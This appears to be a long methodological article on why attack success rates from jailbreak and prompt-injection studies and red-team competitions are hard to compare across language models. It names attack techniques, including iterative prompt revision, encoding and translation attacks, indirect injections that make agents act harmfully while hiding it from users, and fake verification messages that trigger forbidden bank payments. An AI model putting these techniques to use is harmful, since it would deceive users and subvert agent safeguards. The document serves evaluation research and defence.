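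Suppose 100 attacks each work half the time, both on the source model and on a second model. A researcher runs each attack ten times on the source and keeps those that succeed at least seven times. About 17 attacks qualify, with an average score of 74%. The researcher then runs them on the second model, where they succeed 50% of the time. The attacks work equally well on both models, but they appear to lose a third of their strength in transfer because the 74% was partly luck.

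More runs per attack would reduce the error. With 100 runs each, the best 17 attacks would average about 57%. With only one run each, every attack the researcher kept would score 100%. In practice, attacks differ in strength, so some of the high scores are genuine and the exaggeration is usually smaller than in this example.

The remedy is to choose the attacks using one half of the data and score them on the other. If the researcher has 20 runs of each attack on the source model, they can use the first ten to decide which attacks to keep and the second ten to measure their success. Luck in the first ten runs has no effect on the second ten. In the example, the selected attacks would score 50% on both the fresh runs and the second model, and the apparent loss would disappear. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, split their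 samples this way when comparing closely related models.

Splitting the data doesn't remove the bias from following up successful attacks. The second model may still have faced unusually strong attacks, so the attack success rate against it can be accurate for those attacks but too high for attacks in general. Selection can make the second model look more vulnerable than it is and also make the attacks look less transferable than they are.

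Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from a competition on the models the attacks had originally broken and on the others. Many failed the second time even on their original models. For the Claude and GPT models, the organisers report that at least half worked again. If, for example, 60% of a model's attacks work on it a second time and 45% work on another model, it makes more sense to compare the 45% with the 60% than with the original 100%.

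A lucky verdict from the judge can have the same effect as a lucky response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, note that researchers usually accept an attack prompt after one harmful verdict, even though the judge may rule differently the next time. They had the judge assess each response ten times and counted an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts were harmful. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they set the judge to give the same verdict every time, so it came from the judge and not from the model under attack.

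Those 12 to 24 points reflect both selection and the strictness of the rule. If a judge calls a borderline response harmful 90% of the time, the response will get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, so the success rate would fall even if nobody had selected the attacks for their high scores. The average verdict on fresh runs would give a better estimate of the exaggeration.

### Real similarities that sparse testing hides

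The same arithmetic can also hide real similarity between models. In the first example, Model A faced all 100 attacks, Model B a random 80 and Model C a random 10. If C had exactly the same vulnerabilities as A, we would expect only four known shared breaks between them, because C would have faced only about four of the 40 attacks that break both. A and B, which are unrelated, would still have an expected 12.8. A simple count would therefore rank the unrelated pair well above the identical one, and so would the Jaccard index, at 0.22 against 0.10. The rate per jointly tested attack ranks the pairs correctly, at 0.16 for A and B and 0.40 for A and C.

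An exact copy is the easiest kind of likeness to detect. If Model C were a copy of Model A, it would match A on all ten attacks, including those that failed, which an unrelated model would do only about once in 700 times. A partial likeness is much harder to detect. If C shared 28 breaks with A, compared with 16 for an unrelated model, we would expect 2.8 shared breaks in ten tests instead of 1.6. That difference is about as large as chance variation, so ten tests would usually be too few to distinguish a partial likeness from none.

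Two rarely tested models are harder still to compare. If each was tested on its own random ten of the 100 attacks, there is about a one in three chance that they have no attack in common. Even if the models are identical, there is about a two in three chance that no attack is known to break both. Treating these empty comparisons as zero similarity makes rarely tested models look dissimilar even when they are alike.

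Running each attack too few times can also hide a similarity between models, even if both face every attack. Suppose two identical models each break 70% of the time on half the attacks and 10% of the time on the other half. The true correlation between their success rates is 1. With one run per attack, chance lowers the correlation between their observed results to about 0.38. With 20 runs per attack, it is about 0.92.

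Researchers can estimate this loss by measuring how consistent each model's results are across repeated runs. They divide the model's runs into two halves, correlate the halves and adjust for the smaller number of runs in each. This gives the reliability of the results, where 1 means no noise. Dividing the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the correlation without noise. In the example with one run per attack, each model's reliability is 0.38, the same as the correlation between the models, so the corrected correlation is 1. Chang and colleagues apply this correction, which dates from 1904, to jailbreak results. It requires at least two runs of each attack, so it doesn't work for tables that report only one.

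For each distortion, there is a figure that would let a reader detect it, if the researchers reported it:

| Distortion | Direction | Figure that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared breaks | Heavily tested pairs look alike, and rarely tested pairs look different | The number of attacks that both models faced |
| Recording only whether a model ever broke | Heavily tested models look weaker and more alike | Attempts and successes for each model |
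| Following up successes | Models tested later look weaker and more like the first | The later model's success rate on attacks that failed on the first |
| Building attacks on one model | Relatives of the source look weak, and distant models look robust | Success rates for attacks built on a model from another family |
| Choosing the best attacks from noisy scores | Attacks look stronger on the source, and transfer looks weaker | The source's success rate on fresh runs of the chosen attacks |
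| Too few common attacks or repeated runs | Real likeness disappears | The number of attacks in common, and each model's agreement with itself |

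## Differences between studies that look like differences between models

The distortions described so far would arise even if every research group measured success the same way. But each group picks its own judge, harmful requests and limit on attempts, and these choices can change a success rate as much as switching models does. Anyone who collects success rates from several papers into one table may therefore mistake a difference between papers for a difference between models.

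Suppose one group reports a 60% attack success rate against Model A and another reports 30% against Model B. Model A may be weaker, or the models may be equally robust and the first group may have used a more lenient judge. More data from the same two groups wouldn't show which is true, because all the results on Model A would still come from the first group. The effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the study, a problem statisticians call confounding.

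An experiment from October 2026 shows how large the problem can be. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the results with three judges. Averaging their published results over the eight attacks gives these success rates:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
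|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, with Vicuna the weakest. But a reader who saw Llama 2's 45% in a paper that used keyword matching and Vicuna's 28% in a paper that used the classifier would conclude that Llama 2 was the weaker model.

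### Judges

Keyword matching only checks for refusal phrases. The classifier learned from human preferences between pairs of responses. The third judge is a language model that scores whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Its instructions come from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, a 2024 benchmark paper which argued that jailbreak developers often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work.

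The judges disagreed most about attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data. Of 150 combinations of request and model, keyword matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the Qwen3 judge four (2.7%). The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

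No single conversion factor would fix this, because neither of the other two judges is always stricter. An attack that wraps requests in a fictional scenario scored zero under the classifier and 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge. The choice of judge can also change how the models rank under a single attack. Under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt, Llama 2 looked the weakest of the three models under the classifier (60%) and the strongest under the Qwen3 judge (8%). Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels, and the same model helped to steer PAIR, so the 8% isn't necessarily correct.

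Chouldechova and colleagues cite a published case in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Their formula for judge error shows how this happens. Let t be the true success rate, d the share of real successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

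d × t + f × (1 − t).

In their example of two equally weak systems measured at 60% and 46%, the gap comes from different detection rates (d) of 90% and 76% and false alarm rates (f) of 30% and 16%. If a paper reports d and f for each model, readers can correct the error by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by d − f. Here that gives 50% for both systems.

The correction works only if the judge can tell success from failure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that, in adversarial testing, they did no better on average than a coin flip. If a judge behaved exactly like a coin, d and f would be equal, so its measured rate would be the same whatever the true rate, and no correction could recover the true rate. The finding is an average over particular attacks and models, so some judges may still be usable in some settings.

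A judge's error rates also have to be measured on responses from the model under test. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Models differ in style, so the same judge may underrate the harm in one model's responses and overrate it in another's. *Position* (2025) describes a related problem with defences, in which a system that uses a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while still letting through whatever the judge misses.

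*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) proposes that researchers check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to catch a badly broken judge, but not to correct precisely for a judge's errors. If 50 of the 100 responses are real successes and the judge detects 80% of them, the margin of error on the 80% is about 11 percentage points.

### Requests and code

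Studies also differ in what they ask the models to do. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely cited set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, on which models "broke" between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities, might violate it for seven, and clearly would not for two. A model tested on such requests will look weaker than one tested on requests for weapons, even if both would respond identically to the same list. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses before any attack ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content.

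Two groups may also run different versions of an attack under the same name. Fang and colleagues worked further on six reproductions that had fallen well short of the published rates, and the average shortfall dropped from 16.2% to 7.6%. They attribute most of the gap to details such as retry logic.

### The number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues also changed how many attempts two attacks could make on Vicuna. At first, the fictional-scenario attack had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that repeatedly rewords the request ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the fictional-scenario attack had five responses and the rewording attack had a single search, the success rates were 66% and 16%, reversing the ranking. Because both limits changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each change contributed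 to the reversal.

More attempts can make a model look weak even without an attack. When Llama 2 answered each of the 50 plain requests once, all three judges gave a success rate of zero. When it answered each request 100 times, the Qwen3 judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and keyword matching counted at least one for all of them. Some of these successes may be judge errors, which also become more likely with repetition. A judge that has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response has about a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one out of 50.

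If studies report enough detail, it is possible to convert their results to a common number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied attackers who make up to N independent attempts at each request and need only one success. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

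1 − C × N^(−a),

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. The share of requests still unbroken therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. With a = 0.4, that factor is about 0.4, so a model that breaks on 50% of requests within 100 attempts would break on about 80% within 1,000. With a = 0.2, the same 50% would grow only to about 68%. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small value of a means fast growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.) Two models can have the same score at 100 attempts and clearly different scores at 1,000.

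To test the method, they estimated *a* from 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, was wrong by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed.

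The method also works when requests receive different numbers of attempts, so it is useful for pooling results. In another test, each request received a random number of attempts, 50 on average, and the researchers predicted the success rate after 200. For the six combinations they list on GPT-4.1-mini, the errors ranged from 0.3 to 5.8 points, compared with 8 to 20 for the simpler method. But the method requires the number of attempts and successes for every request. Each estimate also applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so the method cannot remove differences between judges. The basic version assumes that every request will eventually succeed, though Feng and colleagues offer an extension for requests that never do. They tested only two target models.

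### The choice of configuration

Most attacks have settings, such as which template to use or how many rounds to run, and papers often report only the result from the best configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, May 2026) proposes reporting two other figures alongside it. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the best success rate minus the average across all configurations tested, divided by the best. It is 0 if every configuration works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

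They tested PAIR and bijection learning, which encodes the request, on 100 requests:

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best | Average | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
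| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

The most effective attack configuration also differs between models. The bijection setting that worked best against Mistral-7B succeeded on 81% of requests, but the same setting succeeded on 1% against Llama-3.1-8B, where the most effective setting reached 17%. A group that tuned the attack on Mistral and reused that setting on Llama would report a gap of 80 percentage points, while a group that tuned it for each model would report 64.

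One objection is that a capable attacker will use the best configuration, so only the best result matters. Maple and colleagues accept that this result is meaningful, but reply that an attacker can also try several configurations, and that different ones succeed on different requests. That is a good argument for reporting Union Coverage, but some of the extra coverage may come from extra attempts. Rerunning the best configuration 36 times would help to show how much.

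Both measures depend on which configurations the researchers include. Six of the 36 bijection configurations on Mistral-7B share the most effective encoding setting, and the Variant Sensitivity Measure falls from 0.803 to about 0.19 when calculated on those six alone. A paper could therefore make an attack look consistent by leaving out the settings that failed. Union Coverage can rise but not fall as researchers add configurations, so models that are cheap to test will tend to look more vulnerable. Maple and colleagues left out leading closed models because testing so many configurations would have cost too much.

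### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The published comparison of 392 responses with one is much like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to define what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources.

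The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each reported rate must accurately measure what it is supposed to measure. The requests have to represent the intended population, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success without favouring any model.

Using the same procedure in every study is neither necessary nor sufficient for results to be comparable. If a developer trains a new model on a public benchmark, the benchmark no longer measures the same thing in that model as in the older one. By contrast, a fair test of toxic speech in Canada would need different material in English and French. Studies with different methods can therefore be comparable, but someone has to show that they measure the same thing.

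### The case for pooling

The best argument for pooling studies is that it covers more models. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models, Maple and colleagues three and Feng and colleagues two, for a total of seven different models. Small studies are also cheap enough for many groups to run, and a finding that holds across different judges and attacks is more convincing than one that depends on a single set-up. A common test harness avoids some of the differences between studies but not every problem with judges. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* had to exclude one attack from its analysis because of a limitation in its evaluator.

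Pooling works best when studies have models in common. Suppose one paper had tested only Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B with keyword matching, and another only Vicuna and Qwen3-8B with the Qwen3 judge. Based on the October results, the first would report 45% for Llama 2 and the second 47% for Vicuna, which look almost equal. But Llama 2 was much stronger than Qwen3-8B under keyword matching, while Vicuna was much weaker than Qwen3-8B under the Qwen3 judge.

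The odds of breaking a model are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the first paper, the odds of breaking Qwen3-8B were about 3.4 times those of breaking Llama 2. In the second, the odds of breaking Vicuna were about 3.0 times those of breaking Qwen3-8B. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that the odds of breaking Vicuna are about ten times those of breaking Llama 2. This estimate through the shared model is fairly close to the direct comparison, which gives about eight under either judge.

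The calculation assumes that changing the judge multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, as does a simple study term in a regression. That assumption fails for the classifier, which puts Vicuna's odds at only about twice Llama 2's. The three real studies are also hard to link, because only Llama-3.1-8B appears in more than one of them, and the two groups that tested it used different attacks. Pooling published percentages from such studies would add models to the table without making them comparable.

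### What a paper has to report

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that these problems are often impossible to correct afterwards unless researchers kept very detailed records. Nguyen and colleagues give a long list of what others would need to reproduce a study. For pooling, the minimum is shorter:

- the exact version of each model, with its system instructions and sampling settings
- the requests used, and the result for every combination of request, attack and model, including failures
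- the number of attempts and successes behind each result, the rule for stopping, and whether later attempts built on earlier ones
- the definition of success, the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates on each model, checked against human labels
- every configuration tried, with its results
- results for at least one model that other studies have tested, preferably with some of the same attacks

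Researchers should also keep the responses, with restricted access to harmful ones, so that others can rescore them with a single judge.

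## Red-team data in which attempts are counted

Most jailbreak papers report successes without recording all the effort behind them. Gray Swan AI's two public competitions are better evidence because the organisers also counted failed attempts. These counts correct for how often people attacked each model, but not for who attacked it, with which attacks or in what order, because participants largely made those choices themselves. Two datasets from 2026 avoid part of this problem because every model faced the same attacks.

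### The 2025 competition

According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the first competition drew about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names, added new scenarios each week and paid out $171,800 in prizes. They rewarded participants for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break something.

The scenarios differed greatly in difficulty. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Suppose attacks on two models succeeded at these rates, but half the sessions on one model were indirect and a fifth on the other. The overall attack success rates would be 16.4% and 10.0%, even though the models were equally robust.

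Judging errors probably raised the rates a little. Participants could appeal rejected attacks to a stronger AI judge and then to a human, but there was no similar process for correcting wrongly accepted attacks. The organisers found some of these when they read a selection of submissions. In one case, the agent was forbidden to speak French, and a participant passed by having it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times.

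The organisers warn that o3's late arrival may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. They could check this by comparing attempts on o3 only with attempts on the other models in the same weeks and scenarios. Every model would then face attackers with the same amount of practice, although some would have practised on the older models and not on o3.

For their transfer test, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (22 models × 44 scenarios × 5), so the source models must be almost equally represented. That makes the sample a good basis for studying transfer, but the organisers' claim that related models share weaknesses still needs a comparison with unrelated models that are equally robust.

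### The 2026 competition

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a second competition, limited to indirect prompt injections, which attackers plant in material that an AI agent will read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) were also near the bottom of the range.

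To limit selection bias, the organisers gave the models random false names, different for each participant, so people couldn't choose a target by its reputation. They listed the models alphabetically by those names and made the first one the default target, so each participant started with an effectively random model.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, a quarter of the total, and the organisers counted the rest as failures without judging them. That is mostly reasonable, since people competing for prizes would normally claim a success. But participants may have overlooked some successes, possibly more often with some models than with others.

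The models also didn't all face the same test. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B can't process images, so the organisers didn't test them on scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest in those scenarios, where 16.2% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where agents call software tools. The organisers say Gemini would still have had the highest attack success rate without the screenshot scenarios, but by a much smaller margin. They also switched off extended reasoning for ten models and left it on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

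### Can uneven attention explain the ranking?

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are due to the models themselves, not to uneven attention from attackers. Most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the organisers found no clear correlation between the number of attackers and the success rate. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady rate on each model, and the models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout.

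This evidence makes some explanations unlikely. For example, if Gemini had looked weak only because attackers got lucky in the first week, the gap between it and the other models should have shrunk later. The stable ranking is weaker evidence against a lasting imbalance. If the best attackers preferred the same models throughout, the ranking would be both stable and biased.

The lack of correlation is weak evidence because there are only 13 models. With so few, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.7, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The organisers' comparison of general capability with attack success has the same limitation. They found a correlation of −0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data fit anything from a strong negative relationship to a mild positive one.

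The number of attackers is also a poor measure of how much attention each model received. If most models had 130 to 160 attackers, the number varied too little to reveal much of a correlation. The number of attempts varied more. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, faced about 12,000 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. The 50 most active participants were responsible for about 88% of all activity, so where they spent their time matters much more than how many others tried a model once or twice.

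Suppose two models are equally robust, and experts succeed on 10% of their attempts against either model while novices succeed on 1%. If experts make 60% of the attempts on one model and 20% on the other, the overall success rates will be 6.4% and 2.8%, even if each model had 150 attackers.

Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because participants could switch targets freely and learn from the results which ones were easy. Some may have stayed with a weak model to collect successes, while others may have looked for a harder one.

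The organisers acknowledge that participants could also carry successful attacks from one model to the next. They found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and in four of the groups every attack came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks covering 21 scenarios and nine models. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when such attacks appeared. The order in which one or two people moved between models could therefore have affected the results.

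These problems probably don't explain the whole ranking. Attacks on Gemini succeeded at 17 times the rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, while in the example above, a model attacked only by experts would have only ten times the rate of one attacked only by novices. But small differences, such as that between Sonnet's 1.0% and Haiku's 1.3%, could easily come from who attacked which model. The organisers say that models will inevitably attract uneven attention in a competition of this size, and that nobody should read the rates as measures of security in real deployments.

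The random default would allow a better test, because each participant's first few attempts, before any switching, form a small randomised experiment with an average of about 36 participants per model. Comparing the same number of early attempts from each person would remove the effect of choosing targets and most of the effect of carrying attacks over. The estimates would be imprecise, because successes were rare and beginners would count as much as experts, but they would show whether the largest gaps remain.

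### What the transfer table measures

The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two other models that hadn't taken part. Every model that could handle all the scenarios faced the same attacks, so the attackers' choice of target no longer mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro had previously been the weakest, but its rate of 45% was now lower than Qwen3 VL 235B's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. Claude Opus 4.5's position is therefore fairly secure, but the order of the weaker models depends on which attacks they faced.

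The result also depends on how the organisers chose the attacks. They sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of source model and scenario. Weak models had more successful attacks to sample, so more of the chosen attacks came from them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the source of 344 attacks and Claude Opus 4.5 of only 44, or 1.6% of the total. The five Claude and GPT models together accounted for 23%.

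An average over this collection can change with the weights. Suppose a target breaks on 20% of the attacks from Gemini and 60% of those from Opus, leaving aside the other sources. The competition's success rates imply about 1,670 successful attacks on Gemini and 60 on Opus, from which the organisers drew the collection's 344 Gemini attacks and 44 Opus attacks.

| What gets equal weight | Average for the target | Question it answers |
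|---|---|---|
| Every success in the competition | 21% | How often would a typical successful attack work on the target? |
| Every attack in the sample | 25% | How often do the attacks in this collection work? |
| Every source model | 40% | If we pick a source at random, how often do its attacks work? |

These averages are all correct, but they measure different things. A developer who wants to know what will happen if someone posts a typical successful attack online would prefer the first. Someone studying relationships between models would usually give each source equal weight, because otherwise the average mostly describes the models that were easiest to break. The limit of nine attacks produces a compromise between the two that is hard to interpret. No weighting can show how a target would respond to attacks that failed on every source model, since the collection contains none.

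The organisers left the source models among the targets for consistency, so each model was also tested on attacks that had already worked on it. This matters most for the robust models. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 2.5% means that about 67 attacks broke it. At least half of the 44 attacks that came from Opus 4.5 itself worked again, so at least 22 of the 67 weren't transfers. Without them, the rate falls to 1.7% or less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a large test of attacks on image classifiers, avoided this problem by removing its 18 source models from the targets.

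The two added models have the opposite advantage. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45%, but nobody in the competition had developed attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. Removing the attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower its rate by only a few points, so most of the gap would remain. The gap still doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people who could adapt their attacks to it.

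Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks found on robust models transferred best. The 44 attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models in 44% to 81% of tries, depending on the model. Attacks found on Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus and worked on Sonnet only 1% of the time. They suggest that attacks that can break a robust model exploit more fundamental weaknesses.

That may be right, but differences between scenarios could also explain the result. In the main part of the competition, attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, probably the easier ones. Gemini's 344 attacks, at no more than nine per scenario, must cover at least 39 of the 41. Attacks from Opus may therefore transfer well partly because they belong to easy scenarios. Comparing sources within the same scenarios would help separate the two explanations. There are also only 44 attacks from Opus,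 each run once per target, so a success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points even if the attacks were independent.

The table also offers weak evidence that models in the same family share weaknesses. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. The published figures imply that attacks from all the remaining sources together succeeded on Opus only about 1% of the time. Sonnet was one of the more robust models, so its attacks may simply have been strong. But attacks from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other target and only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus. This fits a weakness shared by Sonnet and Opus better than attack strength alone. However, attacks from Haiku, which belongs to the same family, didn't succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus.

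### Running every attack on every model

A crossed design runs every attack on every model under the same conditions, so no model faces an easier set. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) used this design to replay 4,371 attacks on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to make a bank's AI agent send money. Each attack ran both as the attacker's last message alone and as the full sequence of messages, each time with and without an external check that blocked forbidden payments. Of the 244,776 planned runs, 225,964 finished.

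Unlike the competitions' transfer tests, the collection includes attacks that failed in the original contest. An average over the collection therefore reflects both failed and successful attacks.

Three of the contest's five levels allowed the agent to pay some recipients but not others. Without the external check, the 2,809 attacks from these levels produced 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. When models saw only the last message, ten attacks succeeded, each on a single model. When they saw the full sequence, 73 attacks succeeded. Of these, 33 succeeded on one model, 28 on two and 12 on three or more. No attack succeeded on more than five of the 14 models.

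Uchibeke concludes that these attacks showed limited transfer, which is true in absolute terms, but the overlap is much larger than chance would produce. The 73 attacks together caused 130 forbidden payments. If those payments had been scattered at random over the 2,809 attacks, only about three attacks would have succeeded against two or more models, but 40 did.

Most of this overlap comes from one technique, a fake message confirming that the recipient had already passed a check. A group of 103 attacks from eight user sessions used it and caused 111 of the 130 forbidden payments. They broke seven models, including both DeepSeek models and both versions of GPT-5.6, but none of the Claude or Gemini models. If each attack had a 15% chance of breaking each of the seven, about 30 would break two or more, which accounts for most of the 40.

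This looks like a shared vulnerability in the strict sense, because all 14 models faced the same attacks, which succeeded at least once against only half of them. But the evidence covers only one technique, from very few people. GPT-6 Astra's clean result may also be partly due to its provider's filter, which blocked 538 runs across the whole study before the prompt reached the model. Uchibeke counted those as runs without a payment.

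The amount of transfer also depends on which outcome is counted. At one level, the instructions told the agent to make properly documented payments to an approved recipient. All 14 models requested a payment on 809 of that level's 1,293 prompts, compared with about 55 expected if the models had responded independently at their average rates. On those 809 prompts the money went to the approved recipient, so the models were responding alike to the same instructions, which isn't evidence of a shared weakness.

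Uchibeke also shows that counting every run as separate evidence can be misleading. The 140 forbidden payments came from only 24 of 790 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. With the external check in place, there were no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs. Treating those runs as independent gives an upper limit of 0.0043% on the true rate. Counting by session gives an upper limit of 0.38%, which is almost 90 times higher and much more believable.

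The study is also limited because people wrote the attacks against one live agent and did not adapt them to the 14 models. Each combination ran only once in each condition, so readers can't tell a reliable attack from a lucky one. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the external check. That is mainly a concern for the claim that the check works, and it is one reason the public release of the individual results is useful.

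Fang and colleagues provide a smaller crossed table in *Jailbreak Foundry*, with 30 published attacks on ten models, all tested with the same set of harmful requests, judge and software. The average success rate ranged from 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B to 78.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success also varied widely between attacks on the same model. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, with a range of 0% to 94% across attacks.

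The crossed table also shows that the best kind of attack depends on the model:

| Kind of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Revises the prompt after each response from the target | 71.5% | 26.8% |
| Draws several candidate prompts and keeps the best | 45.0% | 50.9% |

If models differed only in overall robustness, and attacks only in overall strength, the same kind of attack should do better on both models. The reversal suggests that GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 have different vulnerability profiles. This is tentative because the table compares six attacks of one kind with five of the other, as Fang and colleagues show in their conference slides.

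Attacks transferred between models much more often in Fang and colleagues' data than in Uchibeke's. Twenty of the 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on six or more of the ten models. The main reason is probably selection, since Uchibeke replayed nearly everything that contestants tried, while Fang and colleagues reproduced attacks that had worked well enough to publish.

A crossed design doesn't correct for how researchers chose the attacks. For 28 of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues reproduced a published result for GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Attacks that had failed on those models may never have been published, so GPT-4o's average of 74.5% may be too high relative to the averages for models the attacks weren't designed for. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-14B also had averages above 70%, so this selection can't be the only reason for high rates.

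The attacks also used the settings from their original papers, including different limits on the number of attempts. Comparisons between models are fair, since all ten faced each attack with the same settings, but comparisons between attacks are less reliable.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) provides direct evidence that the model used to develop attacks affects the results even when every model faces the same attacks. It tested six models on 3,932 candidate attacks, which the researchers had developed on one of the six. The most successful method ranked first on every model, but its lead was much smaller on the other five. Two weaker methods worked better on another model than on the one used to develop them.

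### Designing and reporting a fair comparison

Organisers should assign some of the attacks at random. Each participant could make a fixed number of attempts on each model, with the order varied so that every model appears in each position equally often. This would spread skill and practice evenly across the models and let organisers compare a model that joined late with the others over the same period. Afterwards, participants could attack whichever models they liked, and the organisers would analyse those attempts separately.

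The main objection to random assignment is that it takes skilled people away from their most promising ideas, and sponsors pay for these competitions to find weaknesses. The random stage would also have to be short, because the 414 less active participants in the 2026 competition made only about 79 attempts each on average, and five attempts on each of 13 models would use up 65 of them. But even a short random stage would give much better evidence about the ranking than the number of attackers per model does.

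The next step is to rerun a common set of attacks on every model. This set should include failed attacks, whereas the 2026 organisers reran 2,679 successful ones. A random sample of 2,679 attempts would contain only about 85 successes, so it makes sense to sample successes and failures separately and record what share of each was drawn. Researchers should also run each attack several times and exclude a source model's own attacks when calculating its transfer rate.

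Transfer experiments needn't be prohibitively expensive. The 2025 organisers estimated that running the models for theirs cost around $1,000, less than 1% of the prize money.

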